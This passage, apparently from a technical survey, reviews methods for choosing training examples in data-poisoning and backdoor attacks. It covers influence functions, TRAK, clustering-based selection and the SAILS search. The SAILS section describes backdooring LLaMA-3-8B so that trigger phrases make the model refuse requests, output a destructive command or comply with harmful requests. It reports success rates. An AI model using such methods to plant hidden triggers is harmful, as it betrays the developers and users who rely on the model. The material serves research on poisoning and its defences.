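They also used influence to work out how to alter training images. Their classifier told dogs from fish, and they retrained only its top layer, which amounts to logistic regression. They separately attacked each of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Invisibly altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction for 57% of these test images, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Ambiguous and mislabelled training images were effective to alter because the model had low confidence in them. The setting was favourable, though, because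 the theory behind influence functions fits logistic regression well.

### Why the estimates can be wrong

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H is invertible. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions on language models, notes that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Their loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, and developers rarely train them to convergence. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal of H to make it invertible. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) instead proposes a method that avoids the Hessian. This method matched but did not clearly surpass the best classical estimates.

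*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that influence estimates are fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also varied with the training settings and the choice of test input.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the gap between the estimates and actual retraining to five sources. Three of them accounted for most of it:

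- The estimate describes what happens if training resumes from the current parameters, whereas retraining usually starts from new random ones.
- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- Training stopped before reaching a minimum, so some of the change on retraining comes simply from training for longer.

The linear approximation and the approximate inverse contributed much less. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead give a good estimate of how the model would change if it lost an example but otherwise kept its predictions much as they were. That estimate may be enough for finding mislabelled data, but it is less useful to an attacker whose victim will train from scratch, as in most of the image experiments.

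Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that even in logistic regression, influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. The paper describes simple poisoning attacks that would escape defenders who use influence functions to look for poison, but that a rescaled version of the estimate would detect.

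### TRAK

Since influence functions work well for logistic regression, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) turn the network into one. Their method, *TRAK*, has five steps:

1. Replace the model's output, the log-odds of the correct label, with a linear approximation around the trained parameters. Each example's gradient then plays the part of its input features.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it from millions of coordinates to far fewer but nearly preserves the dot products.
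3. Apply a standard formula for logistic regression to these shorter vectors.
4. Average over several models trained on random subsets of the data, because the same training procedure can produce models that behave differently.
5. Set the smallest scores to zero and reduce the rest slightly.

The score from step 3 for training example i and test input z is

τᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where φ = a shortened gradient of the output, Φ = the matrix of these gradients for all training examples, and pᵢ = the probability that the model gives to example i's label. The structure is the same as before. φ(z) is the reference gradient, ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian, and φᵢ(1 − pᵢ) corresponds to the candidate's gradient.

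Park and colleagues tested the scores by training models on 100 random halves of the training data and checking how well the summed scores predicted the ranking of the models' outputs. TRAK did about as well as the best existing method, which has to train thousands of models, but used less than a hundredth of the computation on average. Ordinary influence functions did much worse.

An attacker has a slightly different aim, which is to find the few best examples to add. A method can predict the effect of training on random halves of the data well and still be wrong about which examples rank highest. As Muhamed and colleagues stress, adding up individual scores also ignores interactions between examples, even if each score is perfect.

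### Influence-Based Fair Selection

Wei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*, tested FUS and RD with faint triggers. With 1% of the data poisoned on ImageNet-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, halving the trigger's strength reduced the ASR of both methods by more than 40 points. As the trigger weakened, FUS chose an increasing share of its examples from a few classes. The backdoor then worked well on test images from some classes and poorly on others.

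Their method, Influence-Based Fair Selection (IFS), takes the same number of examples from every class. It begins with a model trained on randomly chosen poison and then repeats these steps for ten rounds:

1. For each class, average the feature vectors of its images to obtain a prototype, and keep only the images closest to it. The share kept ranges from a fifth to a thirtieth, depending on the dataset.
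2. Estimate the influence of each remaining image, once poisoned, on the average loss over a triggered validation set.
3. Poison the highest-scoring images in each class, in equal numbers, and retrain.

With a faint trigger blended over the whole image, IFS achieved an attack success rate of 57.5% on ImageNet-10, compared with 49.5% for FUS. The rate with IFS exceeded 50% in every class, while the rate with FUS was 30% or lower in several. IFS also beat the other selectors in most of the paper's tests. The exceptions were on ImageNet-10 and Raf-db, a facial expression dataset, at the smallest budget.

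A further test with a stronger blended trigger separated the contributions of the two additions to plain influence ranking:

| Selection by influence | ASR on ImageNet-10 | ASR on Raf-db |
|---|---|---|
| All images, no class quotas | 64.5% | 79.9% |
| All images, equal numbers per class | 67.3% | 81.9% |
| Images near the prototypes, no class quotas | 68.9% | 83.2% |
| Images near the prototypes, equal numbers per class | 70.9% | 84.9% |

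Choosing equal numbers from each class added only two or three points, so class imbalance is unlikely to explain most of the 40-point drop with faint triggers. Keeping only images near the prototypes helped more, although Wei and colleagues introduced this step mainly to save computation. Discarding nine tenths of the candidates could not have improved the result if the influence estimates had been accurate and the examples had not interacted. The filter probably removes unusual images whose estimated influence is too high. It leaves typical members of each class, much like the easily recognised images that learnable poisoning sample selection prefers.

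IFS takes less computation than calculating influence for every image, but it still retrains for 70 passes in each of its ten rounds on image data. RD's search on CIFAR-10 took 60 passes in total.

### Size against direction in a targeted attack

*Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peery, 2023) compares selecting examples by gradient size and by gradient direction in the same attack. The victim fine-tunes a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular test image, for example by labeling a dog as a frog. The attacker can only add faint noise to training images of frogs and cannot change their labels.

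The attack builds on Witches' Brew, a method that Geiping and colleagues published in 2021. It adjusts the noise until the combined gradient of the poisoned images points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the test image with the wrong label. Training on the altered frogs then has much the same effect as training on the mislabelled dog. Witches' Brew chooses the images at random, and Peery tried two alternatives:

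- Gradient magnitude selects the images for which small changes to the pixels would improve the match fastest. This gradient is over an image's pixels, unlike the gradient norm defined earlier, which is over the model's parameters.
- Cosine selection takes the images whose parameter gradients already match best before the attacker adds any noise.

In the main tests, the attacker could poison 1% of CIFAR-10 and alter only half or three quarters of each image. With the same method of choosing patches, the attack succeeded in 23 of 39 training runs with random images, 34 of 36 with gradient magnitude and 35 of 36 with cosine selection. The gain over random choice is large, even though each poisoned set accounted for several of these runs, so there were closer to a dozen independent trials per method.

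With a budget of 0.1% and no limit on patches, gradient direction mattered more than magnitude. Only cosine selection succeeded, and it did so in all three runs. The attacker's average loss was 0.2 with cosine selection, 3.0 with selection by gradient magnitude and 8.7 with random images. This comparison used a single pair of classes, and Peery assumed the attacker knew the victim's architecture, starting parameters and training procedure.

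Images chosen by cosine selection would also stand out to a defender who computed the same score, which Hammoudeh and Lowd had proposed for detecting poison. A simpler defence stopped all the attacks at the 0.1% budget. The victim blended training images together, pasted parts of one into another and softened the labels.

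## Choosing examples by their place in representation space

Scores based on loss or gradients usually need a model trained for the victim's task. An attacker without one can still use a published, pretrained network to measure how similar images are, and then look for unusual images, typical images or a varied set.

### Features, similarity and clusters

An image classifier transforms a picture layer by layer, and its last layer turns the result into a score for each class. The numbers that enter this last layer, often several hundred, form the picture's feature vector. Training tends to give pictures of similar things nearby feature vectors, so two pictures of trucks are usually close together even if few of their pixels match.

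The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, applied here to features instead of gradients. For vectors scaled to length 1,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so ranking by distance and ranking by cosine give the same order.

K-means clustering is the standard way to find groups of similar images. It starts with k provisional centres. It then assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. This keeps the average squared distance from a vector to its centre small.

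An attacker with a public encoder can compute every candidate's feature vector in one pass over the pool, without training a proxy model or guessing the victim's settings. But a general-purpose encoder may miss differences that matter for the victim's task, such as those between two speed-limit signs.

### Similarity between an image and its triggered copy

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, score each candidate by how little the trigger moves it:

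s(x) = cos(E(x), E(x′))

where E = the encoder and x′ = the image x with the trigger added. In a dirty-label attack, x and x′ belong under different labels. If their features nearly coincide, the network has to separate two almost identical inputs, and only the trigger distinguishes them. Images selected by the Filtering-and-Updating Strategy (FUS) also had higher similarity than random ones.

On CIFAR-10, the 500 images with the highest similarity gave a much higher attack success rate (ASR) than the 500 with the lowest, but 500 random images did better than either set. Choosing 500 at random from the 5,000 most similar images gave the highest ASR. Li, Sun and colleagues attribute this to variety, since the highest-scoring images are concentrated in a few parts of the feature space. The curvature score used in FUS++ showed the same pattern.

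The Proxy attack-Free Strategy (PFS) keeps the top m × B candidates, where B is the poison budget, and draws B of them at random. With a budget of 500 out of 50,000 images, m = 1 would select the 500 top-ranked images, and m = 100 would select at random from the whole dataset. The attack success rate rose and then fell as m increased, and the published setting is m = 10.

PFS beat random selection in all 72 combinations of trigger, network and image augmentation tested on CIFAR-10. The average gain in ASR ranged from 4.4 points for a patch to 8.0 points for a trigger that differs from image to image. Running FUS inside the filtered pool usually raised ASR further, but it requires the repeated training that PFS was meant to avoid.

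"Proxy attack-free" means that the attacker runs no trial backdoor attack, though they may still need to do some training. The default encoder is a classifier trained on the clean version of the victim's dataset. An encoder trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, also gave considerable gains. Li, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that similarity only removes poor candidates and does not identify the best ones.

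### Unusual members of the target class

*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu et al., 2025) considers a clean-label attacker who supplies the data for a single class, such as a botanist who sends in photographs of a local plant or a person who provides pictures of their own face for a recognition system. The attacker cannot see the other classes or the victim's model, so they cannot train an ordinary proxy classifier.

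The attacker can still find images that look unlike the rest of the class. The score is the average cosine distance to an image's k nearest neighbours within the target class:

s(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ (1 − cos(g(x), g(xᵢ)))

where g = a public encoder and x₁, …, xₖ = the neighbours. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores. The reasoning is the same as for other hard examples in clean-label attacks. On one CIFAR-10 class, the score had a correlation of 0.50 with a difficulty measure from a classifier trained on all ten classes. It therefore captures some of the same information, but not all of it.

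Nguyen and colleagues tried two encoders, a supervised one trained on ImageNet and a self-supervised one. They also trained a proxy on the target class together with unrelated images, and chose the target-class images with the highest loss. For this proxy, they either kept the unrelated images in their 200 original classes or merged a sample of them into one class.

The table gives ASRs when the attacker poisoned 10% of the target class, which was 500 images on CIFAR-10 and 150 on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The victim trained a ResNet-18.

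| Selection | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, blended | CIFAR-10, signal | GTSRB, patch | GTSRB, blended | GTSRB, signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0% | 37.6% | 60.5% | 5.8% | 41.5% | 48.1% |
| Self-supervised encoder | 91.7% | 52.9% | 80.6% | 10.9% | 48.0% | 57.1% |
| Supervised encoder | 92.1% | 60.9% | 85.4% | 8.5% | 47.9% | 56.1% |
| Unrelated data, many classes | 81.3% | 56.9% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 43.2% | 47.6% |
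| Unrelated data, one class | 80.8% | 57.3% | 79.1% | 6.2% | 50.1% | 51.7% |

On CIFAR-10, every variant did far better than random selection. Gains were smaller on traffic signs, which look little like the images used to train the encoders, and the patch attack hardly worked there with any selection rule. The many-class proxy could even do worse than random selection. With the blended trigger on traffic signs, it had an ASR of 20% against a different network, VGG-19, compared with 26% for random selection.

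A self-supervised encoder seems the safer choice for an attacker when the victim's images are unlike ImageNet. In a face-recognition test with half of the target class poisoned, it gave an attack success rate of 62%, compared with 40% for the supervised encoder and 29% for random selection.

Poisoning the images ranked most ordinary is less effective than poisoning random ones. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a trigger optimised for clean-label attacks, the average attack success rate was 89.7% for the most unusual images, 56.2% for random images and 13.1% for the most ordinary images.

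Looking only at close neighbours helped slightly. With the signal trigger, ASR was 82.4% for k = 5 and 77.3% for k = 5,000, which covers the whole class. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small k separates outliers from ordinary images more sharply. The attacker also doesn't need the whole class. With half as many images poisoned, choosing from only a fifth of the class still gave an ASR of 68.9%, compared with 45.3% for random selection.

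Knowing the other classes helped surprisingly little. When the attacker could train a proxy on all of CIFAR-10 and choose images by loss, ASR was 87.6% for the patch and 80.8% for the signal trigger, close to the results with the self-supervised encoder. For the blended trigger, choosing images by loss achieved 58.2%, compared with 52.9% for the encoder at the same budget. The paper's comparison shows the encoder ahead with 66.5%, but this matches its result for twice the budget.

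Unusual images might be easier for a defender to filter out. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with spectral signatures, a defence that removes outliers in the victim model's feature space. With the patch, it caught 58% of the selected images and 33% of randomly chosen ones. With the blended trigger, it caught 53% of the selected images and 76% of the randomly chosen ones. It also discarded about half of the clean images in every case, so it was of little practical use against either kind of selection.

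### Covering the whole pool

Distributional Feature Coverage Sample Selection (DFCS), which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026 for dirty-label attacks, tries to represent the whole candidate pool with very few images. With a budget of B, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Compute a feature vector for every image outside the target class with a public encoder, and scale it to length 1.
2. Run k-means with k = B, which gives one cluster for each image the attacker may poison.
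3. From each cluster, take the image nearest the centre.
4. Add the trigger to these B images and give them the target label.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, B was 20, so each chosen image represented 2,250 candidates on average. Unlike PFS, DFCS doesn't use the trigger to choose images, so the same images can be used with any trigger.

Step 3 uses the nearest image because a cluster's centre is an average, which rarely coincides with a real image. Suppose the attacker represents a cluster C, with centre μ, by an image with features hₛ. The total squared distance from the cluster's members to this image is

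Σ ‖hᵢ − hₛ‖² = Σ ‖hᵢ − μ‖² + |C| ‖hₛ − μ‖²

Only the last term depends on the choice, and the image nearest the centre makes it smallest.

Yang and colleagues support the method with a bound on how well a small set can stand in for the pool. They compare the average effect of poisoning the chosen images with the average effect of poisoning every candidate, over one small training step. Two kinds of error can separate these averages:

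Δ₂ = (1/n) Σᵢ minₛ ‖hᵢ − hₛ‖²

Γ = Σₛ |wₛ − 1/B|

where n = the number of candidates and wₛ = the share of them whose nearest chosen image is s.

Δ₂ measures uncovered regions. It is large when many candidates have no chosen image nearby. Γ measures unequal regions, because each chosen image counts once in training however many candidates it represents. If one image represents 80% of the pool and another represents 20%, Γ = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The gap between the two averages is then at most

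η (L √Δ₂ + M Γ)

where η = a step size, L = how fast an image's effect can change as its features change, and M = the largest effect of any chosen image.

K-means is designed to reduce Δ₂ and does not directly reduce Γ, although DFCS had the lowest average Δ₂ and the lowest average Γ among eleven image-selection methods. The measured errors only partly matched the theory. Across the eleven methods, the rank correlation between √Δ₂ and the error it should predict was 0.81, but the corresponding correlation for Γ was 0.45.

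A more basic limitation is that the bound describes how faithfully a set represents the average candidate, whereas an attacker would prefer a set that works better than average. If a set of images were unusually effective, its difference from the pool's average would count as error under the bound. The argument for coverage therefore depends mainly on tests of the attack itself.

In those tests, with a patch trigger and 20 CIFAR-10 images, DFCS had a mean ASR of 98.3% over five runs. Yang and colleagues then changed parts of the selection:

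- Random images with the same number from each class as DFCS had an ASR 10.96 points lower.
- A random image from each cluster, instead of the one nearest the centre, lowered ASR by 7.40 points.
- Clustering each class separately, with the same number of images per class, lowered it by 1.39 points.

Class mix explains some of the benefit, since ordinary random selection had an attack success rate of 81.2%, about 6 points below random selection with the matched mix. Xia and colleagues found that copying the class mix of FUS didn't help, but their budgets were larger. With only 20 random draws from nine classes, any given class has almost a one-in-ten chance of contributing no image. The second comparison suggests that it matters how typical each image is of its region, as well as how spread out the images are.

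The attack's success depended heavily on how coverage was defined. K-center minimises the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen image, instead of the average distance. Its ASR was only about 51%, far below random selection, while the other four clustering methods tested reached about 95% or more. K-center can select an isolated image in feature space that represents almost no other images.

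The choice of encoder mattered less. Five encoders, including CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, gave between 95.5% and 98.3%. In *Wicked Oddities*, CLIP was noticeably worse than the other encoders at finding unusual images, perhaps because captions omit fine visual detail. Finding the centre of a large group may require less precision than finding its outliers.

DFCS was less effective in some other conditions, with an ASR of about 90% when the victim used a small transformer and between 86% and 92% when the victim trained with Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent. The comparisons with altered versions of DFCS all used 20 images and one trigger. The advantage of planned coverage probably shrinks as the budget grows, because a large random set also covers the pool reasonably well.

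### Near, far or typical

PFS favours images close to their own triggered copies, *Wicked Oddities* favours images far from the rest of their class, and DFCS favours typical ones. The attacks handle labels differently, so these recommendations conflict less than they seem to.

In a clean-label attack, a typical image already supports its own label, so the trigger adds little. In a dirty-label attack on the class "truck", the candidate may be a picture of a cat, and only the trigger supports the new label. Nguyen and colleagues say this is why dirty-label attacks need less poison. Since every candidate already conflicts with its new label, the attacker can focus on making the backdoor work for all kinds of test image, which favours typical and varied examples. K-center selected outliers for a dirty-label attack and did worse than chance, which fits this explanation.

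PFS fits too. It measures similarity between two versions of one image, not between different images, and its random draw preserves variety.

An attacker who has no labels needs to choose similar examples rather than varied ones. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on self-supervised learning, in which the victim trains an encoder on unlabelled images. The attacker has to associate the trigger with one class, but doesn't know which images share a class. One solution is to run k-means and poison images from a single cluster, but the result depends on the random starting centres. In one run 87% of the cluster came from a single class, and in another only 45% did, which made the backdoor weaker.

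The alternative is to look for a tight group that stands apart from everything else. For each image x, the attacker considers its M nearest neighbours, where M is the poison budget, and computes

c(x) = Σ f(x)·f(x⁺) − Σ f(x)·f(x⁻)

where f = an encoder, x⁺ = each image in this group and x⁻ = each of the M most similar images outside it. The attacker poisons the group with the highest score. This rule has no random starting point, and Wang and colleagues found that using both sums worked better than using either alone. Both this method and clustering beat random selection by a wide margin.

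*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) directly compares near and far images in a backdoor attack that has to stay weak at first. The attack exploits machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. The attacker adds a trigger to images from the target class and from another class, without changing any labels. The model then links the trigger to both classes, which keeps the backdoor weak and hard to detect. Later the attacker asks the victim to forget clean images from the other class, which breaks the trigger's link with that class but leaves its link with the target.

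The method picks the images from the other class whose features, once the trigger is added, are least similar to the target class's average features. Arazzi and colleagues compared these with the most similar images and found that the least similar ones hid the backdoor better before unlearning. After unlearning, the two choices worked about equally well, with the least similar images slightly ahead.

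The comparison with random images shows even more clearly that selection mainly helped conceal the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, random images gave an ASR of 86% before unlearning and 81% after, while selected images gave 39% before and 93% after. On the other three datasets, selection also kept the initial ASR below 30%, but random images gave a higher ASR after unlearning. For an ordinary backdoor, which should work immediately, random choice would have been better on those datasets.

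### Choosing classes in federated learning

Attackers can also use features to choose between whole classes. *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis* (Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma, 2022) considers an attacker who wants a model to misclassify one source class and doesn't mind which wrong class it picks. A spammer, for example, only needs the filter to label an email as something other than spam.

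One attack averages the feature vectors of each class and picks the target class whose average is nearest the source class's. Moving the source images across a nearby boundary takes a smaller change to the model, so the change is more likely to survive when the server averages it with honest updates. The attacker then relabels the source images as the target class, trains on them and scales the update to a normal size.

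In tests on three image datasets, one of 100 clients was malicious, and the server selected it about once every ten rounds. The attack succeeded on 51.5% of source images on average. Plain label flipping, averaged over all possible target classes, succeeded on 14.0%, and label flipping with the same scaling succeeded on 18.5%. This suggests that the nearest class is a much better target than a typical one, but it doesn't show that it is the best.

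An attacker who has data only for the source class can try each wrong label and choose the one that produces the smallest gradient in the model's last layer. Choosing individual images by Representation Distance favours large gradients, but here the attacker wants a change that needs only a small update. The average success rate was 36.1%, but it was 3.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

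*Partner in Crime* (2024) starts from a fixed source and target and recruits other classes to help. In this method, called BoTPA, Sun, Sugrim and colleagues first look for classes whose gradients point in similar directions to the source's. Feature similarity then determines how far to alter their labels. If z is one of these classes, its new label is

λ · target + (1 − λ) · z

where λ = the average cosine similarity between the features of z and those of the source class. With λ = 0.3, the label becomes 30% target and 70% z. If λ is negative, the label stays as it was. Small shifts of this kind leave the model's accuracy on the other classes almost unchanged.

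BoTPA raised the success rate of a label-flipping attack by a relative 15% to 42% for the median pair of source and target classes, depending on the dataset and the share of malicious clients. The absolute gains were often modest. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 13.2% to 15.2% when 5% of clients were malicious, and from 31.4% to 43.1% when 30% were. When Sun, Sugrim and colleagues instead altered the labels of randomly chosen images from other classes, the gains were smaller, and for some class pairs the attack was weaker than with no extra images.

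## Choosing a poisoned set as a whole

Taking the highest-scoring candidates gives the best poisoned set only if the set's effect equals the sum of its members' separate effects. Examples interact during training, so their effects often don't add up this way.

### Redundancy and complementarity

Muhamed and colleagues write the value of a poisoned set S, such as its attack success rate (ASR), as

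R(S) = c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + …

where c = the value with no poison, aᵢ = the individual contribution of example i, and bᵢⱼ = the extra effect of having i and j in the set together. The dots stand for terms that involve three or more examples. Two examples are redundant if bᵢⱼ is negative, so that together they achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. They are complementary if bᵢⱼ is positive. Pointwise scoring estimates the a terms and ignores the rest.

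Suppose an attacker can poison two examples, and that A, B and C would add 0.30, 0.28 and 0.20 to the ASR on their own. A and B are nearly the same, so their pair term is −0.25. A and C complement each other slightly, so their pair term is +0.05. Choosing the two highest individual scores gives A and B, which together add 0.30 + 0.28 − 0.25 = 0.33. A and C together add 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.55.

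The scores in the example are already exact, so better individual scores would not fix this. Muhamed and colleagues prove that the loss from ranking examples individually can be arbitrarily large. In their construction, the pool has two groups of k examples. Each example in the first group is worth 1 and each in the second slightly less, but every pair within the second group adds a bonus M. With k = 4 there are six such pairs, so the second group is better by almost 6M, yet ranking examples individually always selects the first. In practice, this loss is limited because an ASR cannot exceed 100%.

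### Why influence does not add up

The standard estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. This sum treats the attacker's loss as linear near the trained parameters, but real losses are curved. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and the attacker's loss is (1 − θ)². If two poisoned examples each increase θ by 0.4, either one alone lowers the loss from 1 to 0.36, a drop of 0.64. Together they lower it to 0.04, a drop of 0.96 rather than the 1.28 given by adding their separate effects.

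Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the curvature. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ, the direction in which example i shifts the parameters. Adding a set S to N training examples then changes the attacker's loss A by about

ΔA ≈ −(1/N) Σᵢ a·uᵢ + (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ K uⱼ

where a = the gradient of A and K = the matrix of its second derivatives. The first sum is ordinary influence. The second contains a term for every pair, which is usually positive when both examples push the parameters the same way. A positive term means a higher loss, so the formula predicts less benefit from a second, similar example. For classifiers, Heo and colleagues prove that two similar examples are redundant if their labels agree and complementary if their labels differ. Since poisoned examples in a backdoor attack normally share one target label, similar ones are likely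 to be redundant.

Heo and colleagues tested the formula on data selection without an attacker. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. Over seven tasks, the average score was 63.0 with random examples, 57.3 with the highest summed influence and 66.9 with the pair terms included. The difference between random choice and summed influence was largest on school mathematics problems, where random choice scored 46.8 and summed influence 19.4. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, summed influence picked most of its examples from a few classes.

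Other evidence favours simple sums. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed 1,700 groups of examples from each of five datasets, retraining a logistic regression model after each removal. Many of the groups consisted of similar examples, which should make the sum inaccurate. Summed influence usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, but it ranked the groups well, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Group size may explain some of this agreement, since the groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data and removing more data tends to change a model more. An attacker compares sets of equal size and cares only about the very best ones, which is a harder test. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the agreement does not hold.

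### Lessons from removing data

Statisticians have studied the closely related problem of finding the k data points whose removal would change a result the most. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that choosing the k points with the largest individual effects can fail to find this set, even in linear regression, where those effects can be computed exactly.

One reason is amplification. If the data contain c copies of a point, removing all of them changes the result by

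c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one, where h = the point's leverage, a measure of how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. With four copies and h = 0.2, the ratio is 16. Removing one copy does little because the other three hold the line in place. Copies therefore matter in opposite ways for removing and adding data. The last copy to go has the largest effect, whereas the first to arrive has the largest effect and later ones add less. A poisoner can't simply reuse a method designed to find influential data to remove.

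The other reason is cancellation, in which removing two points has less effect than removing one of them. A greedy procedure partly fixes both problems by removing the most influential point, refitting the model, and repeating. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods for checking whether dropping less than 1% of the data could reverse the conclusion of a linear regression. The greedy procedure was the only one that passed every test.

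Greedy selection can still miss the best set, because the best single point may not belong to that set and greedy selection never reconsiders a choice. A classical theorem guarantees that it reaches at least 63% of the best possible value if each addition brings diminishing returns, but Hu and colleagues argue that the effects of removing data probably do not meet this condition.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve the problem exactly for regressions in which one coefficient is of interest. The effect of removing a set S is then a ratio,

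W(S) / G(S)

where W(S) = the sum of the removed points' scores and G(S) = the spread of the data that remain. Each iteration gives every point a score that combines its contributions to W and G, takes the k highest, and recomputes the balance between the two from the result. The procedure usually settles after about three iterations. It took less than 0.2 seconds to find the best 100,000 points out of a million, although trying every set of ten out of a hundred would take about 200 days.

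The exact answers showed that the best set of four does not always contain the best set of three. Greedy selection usually came close to the best value, though often with different points. In data from a microcredit trial in Mongolia, however, its value dropped below the best after one such change in the best set and stayed below it from then on. For a poisoner, the value of a set matters more than its exact members, so greedy selection would often be good enough if it didn't require so much computation. Neural networks have no such formula, so each greedy step needs a training run for every remaining candidate.

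### How SAILS searches for a set

Muhamed and colleagues' method, SAILS, uses a cheap prediction to decide which sets deserve a real training run. The main tests fine-tune LLaMA-3-8B, an earlier model of the same size, with three different backdoors:

- Refusal: the model should refuse ordinary requests that begin with a certain phrase.
- Command: the model should answer such requests with a destructive computer command.
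- Compliance: the model should agree to harmful requests that begin with a passphrase.

In the smaller version of these tests, the attacker poisons four, five and two examples respectively, from pools of 800 or 900. There are 100 or 200 clean examples. SAILS proceeds as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on each of 500 random poisoned sets. For each set, record the triggered loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the target response to triggered prompts.
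2. Train a small text model, the scorer, to predict this loss from the text of the set.
3. Propose 500,000 new sets and score them all.
4. Audit ten of them with real fine-tuning runs. Eight are the highest scorers and two are random.
5. Refine the scorer by retraining it with the new results, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The attacker then uses the best set tested in any run. The scorer predicts loss rather than ASR because 82% of random sets in the refusal setting had an ASR of zero, which leaves little signal for training. Refinement matters because the shortlist comes from the extreme top of the scorer's ranking. A sample of 500 random sets has only about a 1% chance of including even one that ranks that high, so the first scorer is trained on almost no sets like those on the shortlist.

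Auditing only a shortlist may miss the best proposal. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. If S* is the best proposed set, R is true value and R̂ is predicted value, then the best audited set falls short of S* by at most

[R(S*) − R̂(S*)]₊ + min [R̂(S) − R(S)]₊

where [x]₊ = x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the minimum is over the audited sets S.

Suppose S* has a true value of 0.80 but a predicted value of only 0.70, and misses the shortlist. Every set on the shortlist must then have a predicted value of at least 0.70. If the prediction for one of these sets was 0.05 too high, its true value is at least 0.65, so the attacker loses at most 0.15, the sum of the two errors. The scorer only has to get one good set onto the shortlist, because the real runs will show which of the other predictions were too high, even if they were far off.

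The guarantee applies only to sets that were proposed. With 900 candidates there are about 27 billion sets of four, so a round of 500,000 proposals includes very few of them. In the compliance setting there are only 319,600 possible pairs, so the scorer could rank them all.

### Results at equal budgets

The table gives each method's ASR on held-out prompts and the number of fine-tuning runs it used. The influence ranking is the strongest that Muhamed and colleagues tried at the larger budget. It combines TRAK scores with the similarity between a candidate's internal features and those of triggered prompts.

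| Selection | Runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average set | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Random, best set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Influence ranking | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| Influence ranking | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |
| SAILS | 3,000 | 78% | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Greedy search with real runs | about 1,600 to 4,500 | 76% | 97% | 61% | 78% |

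When each method gets 1,500 runs, SAILS beats the strongest influence methods by 21 points. The paper's headline lead of 30 points compares SAILS at 1,500 runs with influence methods at ten. At 1,500 runs, the influence ranking does no better on average than random sets, because it helps in the refusal setting but does worse in the other two.

The figures for SAILS are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best version in each setting. Searching and auditing as described above gave 67%, 88% and 62% in a comparison of search methods. In the refusal and command settings, the best version instead improved a set by swapping one example at a time.

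An influence ranking is a reasonable choice for an attacker limited to about ten runs, which are too few to train a scorer. On SmolLM-360M, a much smaller model, TRAK achieved 36% with ten runs. The best random set overtook it before 100 runs and levelled off at about 44%. SAILS reached 68% with about 370 runs, while TRAK rose to 54% with 1,500. But influence rankings are unreliable with few runs. In the compliance setting, TRAK without the feature similarity had an ASR of 0% after ten runs, compared with 28% for an average random set.

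A scorer trained on small runs can also help choose poisoned sets for full-scale ones. Muhamed and colleagues used about 1,500 runs of the smaller tests to choose sets for a version with longer training, more clean data and five or nine poisoned examples. They then audited the shortlist with ten full-scale runs, and the average ASR was 69%. Random search achieved 52% with the same total computing time, equivalent to 120 full-scale runs.

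SAILS's lead over random search varied across other tasks. For a model that writes computer commands, SAILS achieved 67% with 1,200 runs, compared with 47% for the best random set. For a shopping agent that the attacker wanted to buy a particular expensive product, SAILS achieved 91% with about 750 runs, and the best random set achieved 84%. Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, was available only through a fine-tuning service that does not provide gradients, so the influence methods could not run. SAILS achieved 72% on this model with 200 runs, compared with 46% for the best random set.

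### How much interactions explain

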